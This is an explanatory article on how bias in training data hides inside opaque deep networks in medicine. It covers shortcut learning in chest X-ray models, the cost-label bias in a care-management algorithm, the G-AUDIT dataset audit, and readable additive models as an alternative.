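# Opaque deep networks in medicine: how bias in the data hides inside them and how it can be found

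## What makes a deep network opaque and why biased data make that dangerous

A deep neural network is a model that turns an input, such as a chest X-ray or a patient's record, into a prediction by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Developers supply past cases with known answers, called labels, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs match the labels well. The developers do not write the rules for the prediction themselves. Researchers have built such networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays, eye disease in photographs of the retina and skin conditions in clinical photographs, and some published studies report accuracy equal to that of specialists.

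A model is opaque when experts cannot explain its predictions by inspecting it. It is biased when its errors affect some patients more than others, often because the training data include too few of those patients or record their illness wrongly. Each is a problem alone, but the combination is worse because a network can learn a fault from its data that nobody will find by inspecting the network.

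### Neurons, layers and training

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results (usually with a constant) and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common function is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Neurons side by side form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights and constants are the network's parameters.

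Training starts from random parameters or, more often in medicine, from those of a network that has already learned to sort everyday photographs. The computer runs a small batch of labelled cases through the network and computes the loss, a single number that grows as the predictions depart from the labels. It then works out, for each parameter w, how steeply the loss would rise if w rose a little, and moves w a small step the other way:

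new w = old w − step size × slope of the loss

Training adjusts a network's weights after each batch of images. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, began with a step size of 0.01, cut it tenfold after each pass through the data that brought no improvement on a separate set of films, and stopped after three such passes. Nothing in this procedure is specific to medicine, so a pattern of pixels that lowers the loss gains weight whether it comes from the lung or from the machine that took the picture.

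Four measures describe how such a model errs. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the model flags. The false negative rate is the share of sick patients it misses, so it equals 1 minus the sensitivity. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients it flags. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random sick patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect ranking.

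### A network small enough to check

Suppose a network receives two inputs from each chest film, each of them 0 or 1. The input x1 records a lung opacity, which is a radiologist's term for a white patch that may be pneumonia and has nothing to do with the opacity of models. The input x2 records the marker that a portable scanner leaves on the film. Two neurons feed one score:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
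score = 2h1 + h2

The network flags a patient whose score is above 1.5.

| Patch (x1) | Scanner marker (x2) | h1 | h2 | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | yes |

If the patch is the true sign of illness, the network is wrong in the row with the marker alone, where it flags a healthy patient because of the scanner. Training could easily produce this error. Hospital staff use portable scanners for patients too ill to go to the radiology department, so the training films might contain no healthy patient with a marker. The network would then classify every training case correctly, and no update would have reduced the weight on the marker.

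Suppose the network is now used on 1,000 new patients. Of these, 100 are sick and show the patch, and 900 are healthy, including 20 who were scanned at the bedside. The network has an accuracy of 98%, a sensitivity of 1.0 and a false positive rate of about 2%. Its AUC is also 1.0, because every sick patient scores at least 3 and no healthy patient scores above 2. Yet it flags all 20 of the healthy bedside patients. Anyone with the table can find this fault and fix it by raising the cut-off to 2.5.

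That check works because there are only four possible inputs. Zech and colleagues shrank every film to 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, the number of possible films would have more than 15,000 digits. Their pneumonia network had 6,963,081 parameters, and ResNet-50, a standard design they used to separate frontal films from side views, has about 25 million. Nobody can list every possible input to such a network, and reading its parameters one by one would tell a person very little.

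### Which properties cause the opacity

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it produces a given output from a given input. They then cannot explain a cancer diagnosis as a doctor might, by pointing to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour. A network is training-opaque when experts cannot say how, in general, its parameters came out of its training data. In that case they cannot explain the diagnosis by appealing to past cases, as a doctor does when she says that earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer.

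Søgaard then considers five properties that other writers have blamed for opacity: size, continuous values, nonlinear functions such as ReLU, hidden units with no assigned meaning, and training on small batches in sequence. To test whether one of them is enough to cause opacity, he adds that property alone to a transparent model and asks whether the model becomes opaque. Removing the property from a network would be a poor test, because the network may have other sources of opacity and stay opaque without it.

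Søgaard's transparent models are the small decision tree, a set of nested if-else questions, and the small naive Bayes classifier, which combines one probability per input feature. He argues that naive Bayes becomes inference-opaque with a million features, because many predictions then depend on a great number of features together, which a person can't grasp even by going through the probabilities one by one. A person can understand that eight favourable words in a film review outweighed four unfavourable ones, but not how thousands of words on each side balance out. Size alone doesn't make the model training-opaque, however, because each probability is still a simple statistic that anyone can recompute from the data.

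He traces training-opacity to the sequence of small updates. Each update depends on the current parameters, so their final values depend on the starting point and on the order of the batches, which developers usually do not keep. Even a network with only two parameters is training-opaque for this reason. Some sequential methods are exceptions. The tree-learning algorithm ID5R, for example, takes in cases one at a time but produces the same tree whatever their order. The other three properties fail his test. ReLU, for instance, is no harder to follow than a tax threshold. The two-input scanner network supports his view because it has ReLUs and hidden units but still fits in a table.

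The case that size is enough to cause inference-opacity seems strong, though Søgaard admits he has no proof that it is the only cause. In comparing deep networks with naive Bayes, he also plays down a difference that matters to anyone looking for bias. An auditor who suspects the scanner marker can look up its probabilities in a naive Bayes model, even one with a million features, but a deep network that takes in raw pixels has no entry for the marker.

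His account also limits what an explanation method can achieve. If size is the trouble, an explanation has to be a smaller model that stands in for the large one, and Søgaard writes the search for it as a minimisation:

minimise: (sum over cases of the disagreement between explanation and network) + λ × (number of parameters in the explanation)

The number λ sets how much weight brevity gets. He calls this the abstractiveness–faithfulness trade-off, and compares it to summarising a long novel on one page or on half a page. Pruning can delete 95% of a network's parameters with little loss of performance, but a network that starts with a million parameters would still have 50,000, far too many to follow. Heat maps, which mark the parts of an image scored as most important, are simple enough to grasp, but the research he cites found them unreliable. Explanations can therefore reduce inference-opacity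 but lose some faithfulness, while making a network linear or discrete would not by itself remove inference-opacity.

He is less hopeful about training-opacity. Overcoming it would require the complete training history, and he counts at least m × n² interactions to summarise for a network with n parameters and m batches. A model that predicted the final parameters from a few characteristics of the dataset would be much smaller, but it would leave out the steps in between.

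### Units that respond to several things

A network may have no single neuron that stands for the scanner, so an auditor can't count on finding one to avoid examining the whole network. The two-input network has none. Its unit h1 is active for the patch, the marker or both, so it stands for neither. Such units are common, and researchers call them polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single neuron that fires for city names in one context and for dates or computer code in others, and adds that this need not be a failure of training.

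Sometimes a neuron responds to more than one feature only because of the choice of axes. Before the ReLU, the two units hold x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, which are the original inputs rotated by 45 degrees and stretched. Someone who knew the rotation could undo it, since half the sum of the two values is x1, the patch, and half their difference is x2, the marker. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a similar rotation to show that every neuron can respond to both features with no information lost.

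Superposition is harder to undo. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap. In the smallest example that Shi and colleagues work through, one number h = f1 − f2 holds two features, each either present (1) or absent (0). A positive h means the first is present, and a negative h means the second is. The code fails only when both are present, because h is then 0, the same as when neither is. If each feature appears independently in one case out of 100, both appear together in one case out of 10,000, so storing two rare features in one number causes very few errors.

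Shi and colleagues show that the best linear formula for reading either feature back from h captures only half of that feature's variance, however rare the features are. So if an auditor's simple linear test for a rare scanner artefact gives a poor result, the artefact may still be present. This theory comes from small models whose features the researchers chose. In a trained medical network, nobody knows the features in advance, and methods such as sparse autoencoders can only estimate them.

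### Secrecy is a different obstacle

People also call a model a black box when its owner will not publish it. Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, users' lack of technical training, and machine learning itself. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. Publishing a proprietary model ends the secrecy, but the model may still be too complicated to understand.

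A widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was secret but simple. Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital record software, released it in 2018. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was a penalised logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a patient's data into a risk, and that hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three outside studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65.

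Wong and colleagues suggest that one reason may have been that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the alarm was partly based on their own judgement. A reader of the published formula could have raised that objection without new data. More than 100 organisations were still using the model in August 2025.

Failures can also go unnoticed in models whose parameters are public. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, examined five such models that answer written questions about medical images. Two of them, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, answered "no" on all 432 X-rays of patients with a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that can kill within hours. Every parameter was open to inspection, but finding this failure took a test with enough X-rays showing that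 one condition.

### How a fault in the data stays hidden

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease, such as a scanner marking. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) described the idea in general terms in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* and illustrated it with a small experiment. They trained a network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures arranged the same way but no better than chance when the shapes switched positions, so it had learned location. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all separated the training pictures equally well, so no test on similar pictures can reveal which of these features a network uses.

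Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by its failure under changed conditions. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) instead defines it by the lack of a causal link to the disease, and lists scanner artefacts, imaging protocols, hospital workflows and demographic imbalance among the sources. The causal definition suits medicine better because, as Zech and colleagues point out, a shortcut based on common medical practice may work at every hospital and still be of little clinical use.

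Their own study tested a full-size counterpart of the two-input network. They gathered 158,323 chest films from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the films from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so a rule that ranked films by hospital alone reached an AUC of 0.861 on the two sets combined. A network trained on both sets reached 0.931 on new films from the same two hospitals. Its AUC was only 0.805 and 0.733 within each hospital separately, and 0.815 on films from Indiana, which were not in its training data.

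Zech and colleagues then tested the cause directly. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while varying how the cases were split between the hospitals. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The same imbalance thus improved the network's score on the standard test and worsened its performance elsewhere. Indiana contributed only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough, but the direction of the change is hard to dismiss.

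Another of their networks could tell without a single error whether a portable film was taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department or on its wards. The network's parameters did not reveal how it did this, and the researchers found out only by looking through the images by hand. The emergency department's scanners came from a different manufacturer, and the archive held their films with the colours inverted.

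An average can hide a fault of this kind even when the test films come from the right hospital. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The average mostly reflected patients already under treatment, because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain. The network did worst on the untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis.

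Kale and Bajwa's results are a weaker example. The two models that missed every pneumothorax had overall accuracies of 53% and 52% on a test where guessing gives 50%, so their averages already showed a problem. MedGemma, the most accurate model they tested, is a better example. It was 70% accurate overall and found 95% of the films with atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but it also flagged 68% of the films without it.

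Shortcuts lead to unequal treatment when they are more common in one patient group than another. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) compared pneumothorax detection in men and women, whose X-rays differed in how often they showed a drain. The performance gap between the sexes was significant in the original data but not after the researchers balanced how often drains appeared in each group. A demographic attribute can also be the shortcut itself. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) reports this for sex and race in networks that classify Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, where a person cannot easily see the shortcut by looking at the image.

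Chance also plays a part, which makes training-opacity a practical problem. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting values in the last stage of training. The ten performed similarly on the standard test, but their AUCs varied significantly more on 287 images from a type of camera that was new to all of them. Ten skin-condition networks made in the same way also varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall, although the researchers call that analysis exploratory and only one skin type (IV on the Fitzpatrick scale) stood out clearly from sampling noise. A hospital that validated one of these networks would therefore have learned little about how another would perform on the same patients.

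Opacity did not cause any of these faults, and removing it would not have fixed them. A printed formula that ranked patients by the cost of their care instead of by how ill they were would be biased even though it was readable. An opaque network can also be fair. The ten skin networks were all equally hard to read, but some had smaller gaps between skin types than others. Grote (2023) similarly argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to stay accurate in new hospitals and on new patients.

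Opacity makes faults harder to find. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) lists hidden bias among the dangers that critics see in opaque medical systems, and Rudin argues that people can detect and debate bias much more easily in a readable model. One row of a table was enough to reveal the fault in the two-input network, whereas Zech and colleagues needed films from a third hospital system to find the fault in theirs.

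## Checking the data for bias before training

Zech and colleagues found their network's fault only after training it. Developers can look for some faults earlier, in the dataset itself. An early check is worthwhile because many models may use the same dataset, and each can learn the same fault. Bias can enter through the choice of patients, gaps in their records, the labels, and the way hospitals take the images.

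### Who gets into the dataset

Sampling bias arises when the patients in a dataset differ systematically from those the model will serve. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (Gichoya, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of AI articles from 2015 to 2019 which found that the data for imaging models came largely from California, Massachusetts and New York, with none from 34 other US states.

Selection bias can also arise before patients reach a hospital. Bystanders who witness a cardiac arrest are less likely to attempt resuscitation if the person is Black, Hispanic or female. People who die before reaching a hospital never have a scan, so a collection of heart images leaves them out. Gichoya and colleagues point out that counting the Black survivors more heavily may not help, because those who survived may differ from those who died.

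The basic check is to compare the dataset with the population the model is meant for. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises doing this for every recorded feature, such as age, diagnosis or slide scanner, using means, percentiles or histograms. Some patterns within the data are legitimate, such as diagnoses varying with age, but the type of slide scanner should not vary with age. The comparison requires a good estimate of the target population, which a hospital may not have.

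A large dataset can still contain few patients of a particular kind. UK Biobank, a British research collection, follows 500,000 people, of whom about 30,000 (6%) have non-European ancestry. Those 30,000 come from many parts of the world, and only a few of them will have any one disease.

### What the record leaves out

Developers can't compare groups that the data don't identify. Gichoya and colleagues cite a review of 23 chest X-ray datasets, most of which reported age and sex. Only two (8.7%) reported race or ethnicity, and one (4.3%) reported insurance status. Developers using the 21 datasets without race or ethnicity can't tell whether a model misses more disease in Black patients. Some countries prohibit collecting data on race and ethnicity.

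A recorded value can also be wrong in a way that depends on the patient. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate oxygen in the blood, have different measurement errors in different racial groups. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* that such a reading may serve as a model's input, its training label or the standard for judging it. If the same device supplies both the training and test labels, a model can reproduce the device's error and still get an excellent test result.

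### A label that measured cost instead of illness

A proxy label is a recorded quantity that developers use in place of the one that matters. The best-known medical case comes from programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are scarce, so American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose who gets in. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to roughly 200 million people a year.

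Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White, all insured, from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to produce a risk score for the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th.

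The researchers then compared the scores with what happened to the patients. They asked whether people with the same score R had the same average outcome Y whatever their race, a property called calibration:

average Y for White patients with score R = average Y for Black patients with score R

Black and White patients with the same score had roughly the same costs of care, but the Black patients were sicker. At the median score, Black patients' care went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients' care $4,995. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at a given score.

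Both results follow from the label the developers chose, which was total medical spending. They reasonably assumed that sicker people cost more. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, transport, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Even an algorithm that predicted cost perfectly would therefore have underestimated how ill Black patients were. The developers had left race out of the inputs, but this did not remove the bias in the label.

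To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase is better read as a measure of the disparity than as a forecast, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which would not be available to any algorithm in advance.

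A more practical test was to train new models on different labels. Obermeyer and colleagues built three in the same way, again without race, and looked at the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile:

| Label the model predicts | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
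| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients and made cost predictions modestly less accurate. Even the health label may be imperfect, since patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random from those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

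After finishing the study, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients in its national data. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the rest of the method. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

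The study was possible because the researchers had unusual access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it was trained to predict, and the patients' later health and costs. An outsider with only the scores and health records could have shown the disparity but would have had to guess at its cause. The researchers did not need to read the algorithm's parameters to explain the disparity, so the same approach would work for an opaque network.

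In *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a June 2026 podcast episode from the American health policy organisation KFF, Obermeyer discussed how far the industry has come since the study. The same basic problem can arise with measures other than cost. Gichoya and colleagues describe an algorithm that predicted length of stay so that case managers could help patients likely to leave hospital early. It learned that people from poorer postal areas tend to stay longer, so it would have directed help away from them. The hospital abandoned it before use.

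### Images that carry the mark of their hospital

Acquisition bias comes from the way hospitals make and process their images. The standard example is the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues, which relied partly on signs of which hospital an image came from. Gichoya and colleagues report that networks for COVID-19 also learned to recognise the institution instead of the disease.

A network can use the hospital as a shortcut only if knowing the hospital helps predict the label and the network can identify the hospital from the image. Developers can measure both before training a diagnostic model.

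*Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for checking medical image data for bias before training. Many of the same researchers extended it to text and tables under the name G-AUDIT in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025). The researchers work at Johns Hopkins University and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. G-AUDIT is the Johns Hopkins and FDA tool covered in ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* in July 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, published in August, identifies it by name.

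### How G-AUDIT scores an attribute

An attribute here is anything recorded about a case besides its label, such as the patient's age, the clinic or the scanner. G-AUDIT scores each attribute separately for utility and detectability.

Utility is how much the attribute tells about the label. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 chest images, half from portable scanners and half from fixed ones:

| Scanner | Disease | No disease | Total |
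|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Fixed | 100 | 400 | 500 |

Disease is present in 60% of the portable images, 20% of the fixed ones and 40% overall. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no label that is positive with probability p is its entropy, measured in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when p is one half and 0 when the answer is certain. Utility is the average drop in entropy from learning the attribute, a quantity called mutual information:

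uncertainty without the scanner: H(0.4) = 0.971 bits
uncertainty with the scanner: ½ H(0.6) + ½ H(0.2) = ½ (0.971) + ½ (0.722) = 0.846 bits
utility: about 0.12 bits

Knowing the scanner thus removes about 13% of the uncertainty. That is enough for a model that ignored the lungs and flagged every portable image to be right in 700 cases out of 1,000.

The same calculation would have given an early warning about the pneumonia X-rays. The most unequal training set that Zech and colleagues built drew equally on two hospitals, with pneumonia rates of 9.9% and 0.1%. In that set, the hospital has a utility of 0.048 bits, about 17% of the uncertainty in the label, which is itself low because pneumonia is rare. If the two rates were equal, the utility would be zero.

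Drenkow and colleagues rescale utility to account for the entropy of the data and correct it for chance agreement, so their published scores are not in bits. They also warn against comparing the size of the scores across datasets. The scores are useful for ranking the attributes within one dataset.

Detectability is how well a model can recover the attribute from the input. The auditors split the dataset into several parts, train a network on all but one to predict the attribute, and apply it to the part left out. They repeat this until every case has a prediction from a network that did not train on it. They then measure detectability as the mutual information between the predicted attribute and the true one.

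When the attribute and the disease are correlated, a network can seem to detect the attribute when it has detected only the disease. Suppose the scanner leaves no trace in the images above. A network could still detect disease and predict "portable" for every diseased patient and "fixed" for every healthy one, and it would be right 700 times out of 1,000. To prevent this, the auditors train separate networks on the diseased and the healthy images. Within either set, detecting disease doesn't help to identify the scanner, so any success must come from something else in the image.

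Pavlak and colleagues tested this safeguard by randomly assigning tags to skin images, more often to those of malignant lesions, without altering the images themselves. Networks predicted the tags from the images better than chance. Once the researchers controlled for malignancy, the estimated information the images carried about the tags was indistinguishable from zero.

The separation is appropriate when the disease affects the input, as a tumour affects how a photograph looks. It can mislead when the inputs contribute to the outcome, as a patient's condition contributes to death. Suppose trauma and disease are unrelated but both can cause death. Among patients who died, those without trauma are more likely to have had the disease, so looking only at deaths creates a correlation between the two. In such cases, G-AUDIT measures detectability on all patients together.

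The last step is to plot the attributes by both scores and first examine those that are high on both. This examination requires a clinician, because a real sign of illness should also predict the label and be visible in the input. For that reason, Pavlak and colleagues left age, sex and the lesion's position on the body out of their list of concerns.

There is fairly good evidence that the scores track real risk, at least for artefacts that researchers insert themselves. Pavlak and colleagues tested 36 combinations of artefact and bias. Their method classed 32 as visible, and the other four, all with light image compression, had almost no effect on the diagnostic networks. The networks' performance fell further as utility rose, and among artefacts of equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to lower it more.

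G-AUDIT includes an optional step that estimates how much AUC a model could lose for a given utility. The auditors insert an obvious mark, such as a watermark, with a chosen utility, train a diagnostic model, and test it on images where the mark's link to disease is reversed. For example, a mark that accompanied disease in training now appears only on healthy cases. The resulting fall in AUC approximates the worst case. Such a complete reversal would rarely occur in a real hospital, so the loss in practice should usually be smaller.

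### What the audits found

Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to the ISIC 2019 collection of 25,331 skin images, with malignancy as the label:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Position on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

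The size of an image file is unrelated to cancer, but it can indicate which camera or clinic produced the picture. The auditors had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions, yet their networks could still recover the original size. The estimated worst-case loss for the three leading attributes was about 0.2 in AUC, and an audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed all of them.

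The Jerusalem Post describes a dataset that combined images from a cancer clinic and a general skin clinic. The clinics used different cameras, and the cancer clinic often placed a ruler beside the lesion to track its growth. A network trained on these images can learn to associate the ruler and the camera with cancer, which won't help it diagnose a lesion from a patient's phone picture.

The earlier audit by Pavlak and colleagues covered HAM10000, a set of skin images from two sites. It ranked image source as the attribute of most concern, followed by skin colour and then rulers and ink markings. Skin colour had no measurable utility in ISIC 2019, however, so a result from one dataset is weak evidence about another.

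Drenkow and colleagues audited 5,201 passages from medical records that were labelled for stigmatising language about patients. For remarks about compliance and about appearance or demeanour, clinical specialty had a higher utility than race or sex. A model that relied on specialty could still treat patients differently by race or sex, because the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were all women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

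The third dataset held 34,386 intensive care records, labelled by whether the patient died. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an absent temperature reading. A model can use a missing value as a shortcut because it may reflect what staff chose to measure. Ventilator use was also highly detectable, but it is a plausible sign of severe illness, so a clinician might well want the model to use it.

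### Faults that an audit can miss

G-AUDIT can score only attributes that somebody recorded. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that it would have found the chest drains that misled pneumothorax networks without researchers having to inspect images. That seems too optimistic, because the archive would need a column stating which patients had a drain, and in the study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues a radiologist noticed the drains. The ISIC audit also excluded every image with a missing attribute, so patients with poor records had no influence on its result.

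A group can also be under-represented when the attribute that defines it has low utility. If a dataset has 990 images of light skin and 10 of dark skin, with the same cancer rate in each group, skin colour has a utility of zero because it gives no information about the label. A network trained on these images may still perform badly on dark skin. Comparing the dataset with the target population would reveal the imbalance.

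A faulty label can also pass the audit, because G-AUDIT does not check whether the label is correct. In the data of Obermeyer and colleagues, Black patients cost slightly more on average than White patients ($8,442 versus $7,540). Comparing race with the cost label would have shown only a weak association, with no sign that the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. The problem appears only when a separate measure of health is added. Black patients had an average of 1.9 active illnesses, compared with 1.2 for White patients.

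Scoring attributes one at a time can miss those that predict disease only in combination. Suppose two hospitals each use two scanners equally often. At one hospital, 60% of images from scanner A and 20% from scanner B show disease, and at the other hospital the rates are reversed. Each scanner and each hospital has an overall rate of 40%, so both attributes have zero utility. Together they carry 0.12 bits, the same as the portable scanner. Auditors can score such pairs as single attributes, but the number of combinations grows quickly and many will contain too few patients for a reliable estimate.

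A warning that is correct about the data is still a hypothesis about the model. If an attribute has high utility and detectability, a network could use it, but another network trained on the same images might rely on signs of the disease instead. Developers have to train the model and examine its errors to find out which it does.

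## Choosing between a readable model and a deep network

In the mid-1990s, an American research project compared several kinds of model for predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that those at high risk could be admitted to hospital and the rest treated as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a readable model. The researchers still chose logistic regression because they judged the networks too risky to use on real patients.

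Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain why. Another model in the project, which learned if-then rules, had produced the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others. The pattern was real because hospitals usually put these patients straight into intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Without hospital care their risk is much higher, so a model that relied on the rule could have led doctors to send home the patients who most needed that care. Death was a proxy label in the sense that the records showed deaths under the usual treatment, while the admission decision depended on the risk without it.

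The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as leaving asthma out of the inputs, but they worried that there might be other patterns like it. For example, pregnant women might also receive more aggressive treatment, and a network might then recommend against admitting them. An auditor who already suspects the asthma rule can test a network for it by changing a patient's asthma entry and comparing the two outputs. In the rule-based model, anyone who read the rules could find it without suspecting it first.

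Later work on the same records suggests that the worry was justified. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) found that a history of asthma lowered the odds of death by 20%, chronic lung disease by 18% and a history of chest pain by more than 30%, whatever kind of model they used. The 1990s project had missed the effects of lung disease and chest pain. Similar patterns appear in newer intensive care records from one American hospital, where patients with extremely high blood sodium were less likely to die than those at the top of the healthy range, probably because doctors treated the extreme cases more aggressively.

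### A model made of curves

Caruana and colleagues found the lung disease and chest pain effects with a generalised additive model. Such a model gives each variable its own curve and adds up the values, along with those for a few chosen pairs of variables:

score = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + f(temperature) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

The score is the logarithm of the odds of death, and the predicted probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The training procedure builds the curves from many small decision trees, so they can take any shape. It fits the single-variable curves first and then searches for pairs of variables that explain the remaining errors. The pneumonia model uses 46 variables and ten of the 1,035 possible pairs, so a doctor can look through all 56 graphs.

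Consider an 86-year-old with asthma and a temperature above 41.5°C, and suppose that all the other terms come to zero. The values for age and fever below are read off the published curves, and the value for asthma is the logarithm of the 20% reduction in odds:

| Term | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| Baseline (a risk of about 10%) | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature above 41.5°C | +1.00 |
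| History of asthma | −0.22 |
| Total | −1.07 |

A score of −1.07 corresponds to a 26% risk of death. Without the asthma term, the risk would be 30%. Unless asthma is part of one of the chosen pairs, it contributes the same −0.22 for every patient who has it, so one graph shows its whole effect on the score. In a neural network, the effect of asthma can vary with all the other inputs and can't be read from any single parameter.

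### How a clinician reads and edits a curve

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a tool that lets doctors redraw the curves of an additive model. A physician and three researchers used it on the pneumonia model. They began with age, the most important variable, whose curve rose from −0.4 for patients in their twenties to 0.5 for those in their nineties.

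Two parts of the age curve looked wrong. The predicted chance of death jumped by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87, and past 100 the risk fell to that of someone about 30 years younger. Very few patients were that old, so the fall could be noise, or people who live that long may be unusually robust. The physician didn't want to risk denying these patients care on such weak evidence. The team replaced the curve between 81 and 87 with a straight line and gave the oldest patients the same risk as slightly younger ones.

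The tool recalculates the model's performance after every edit. Raising the predicted risk for the oldest patients affected 28 people in a sample of 5,000, turned two correct predictions of survival into false alarms and lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. The tool also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women, who live longer on average. An edit can therefore change the errors for one patient group while barely changing overall accuracy.

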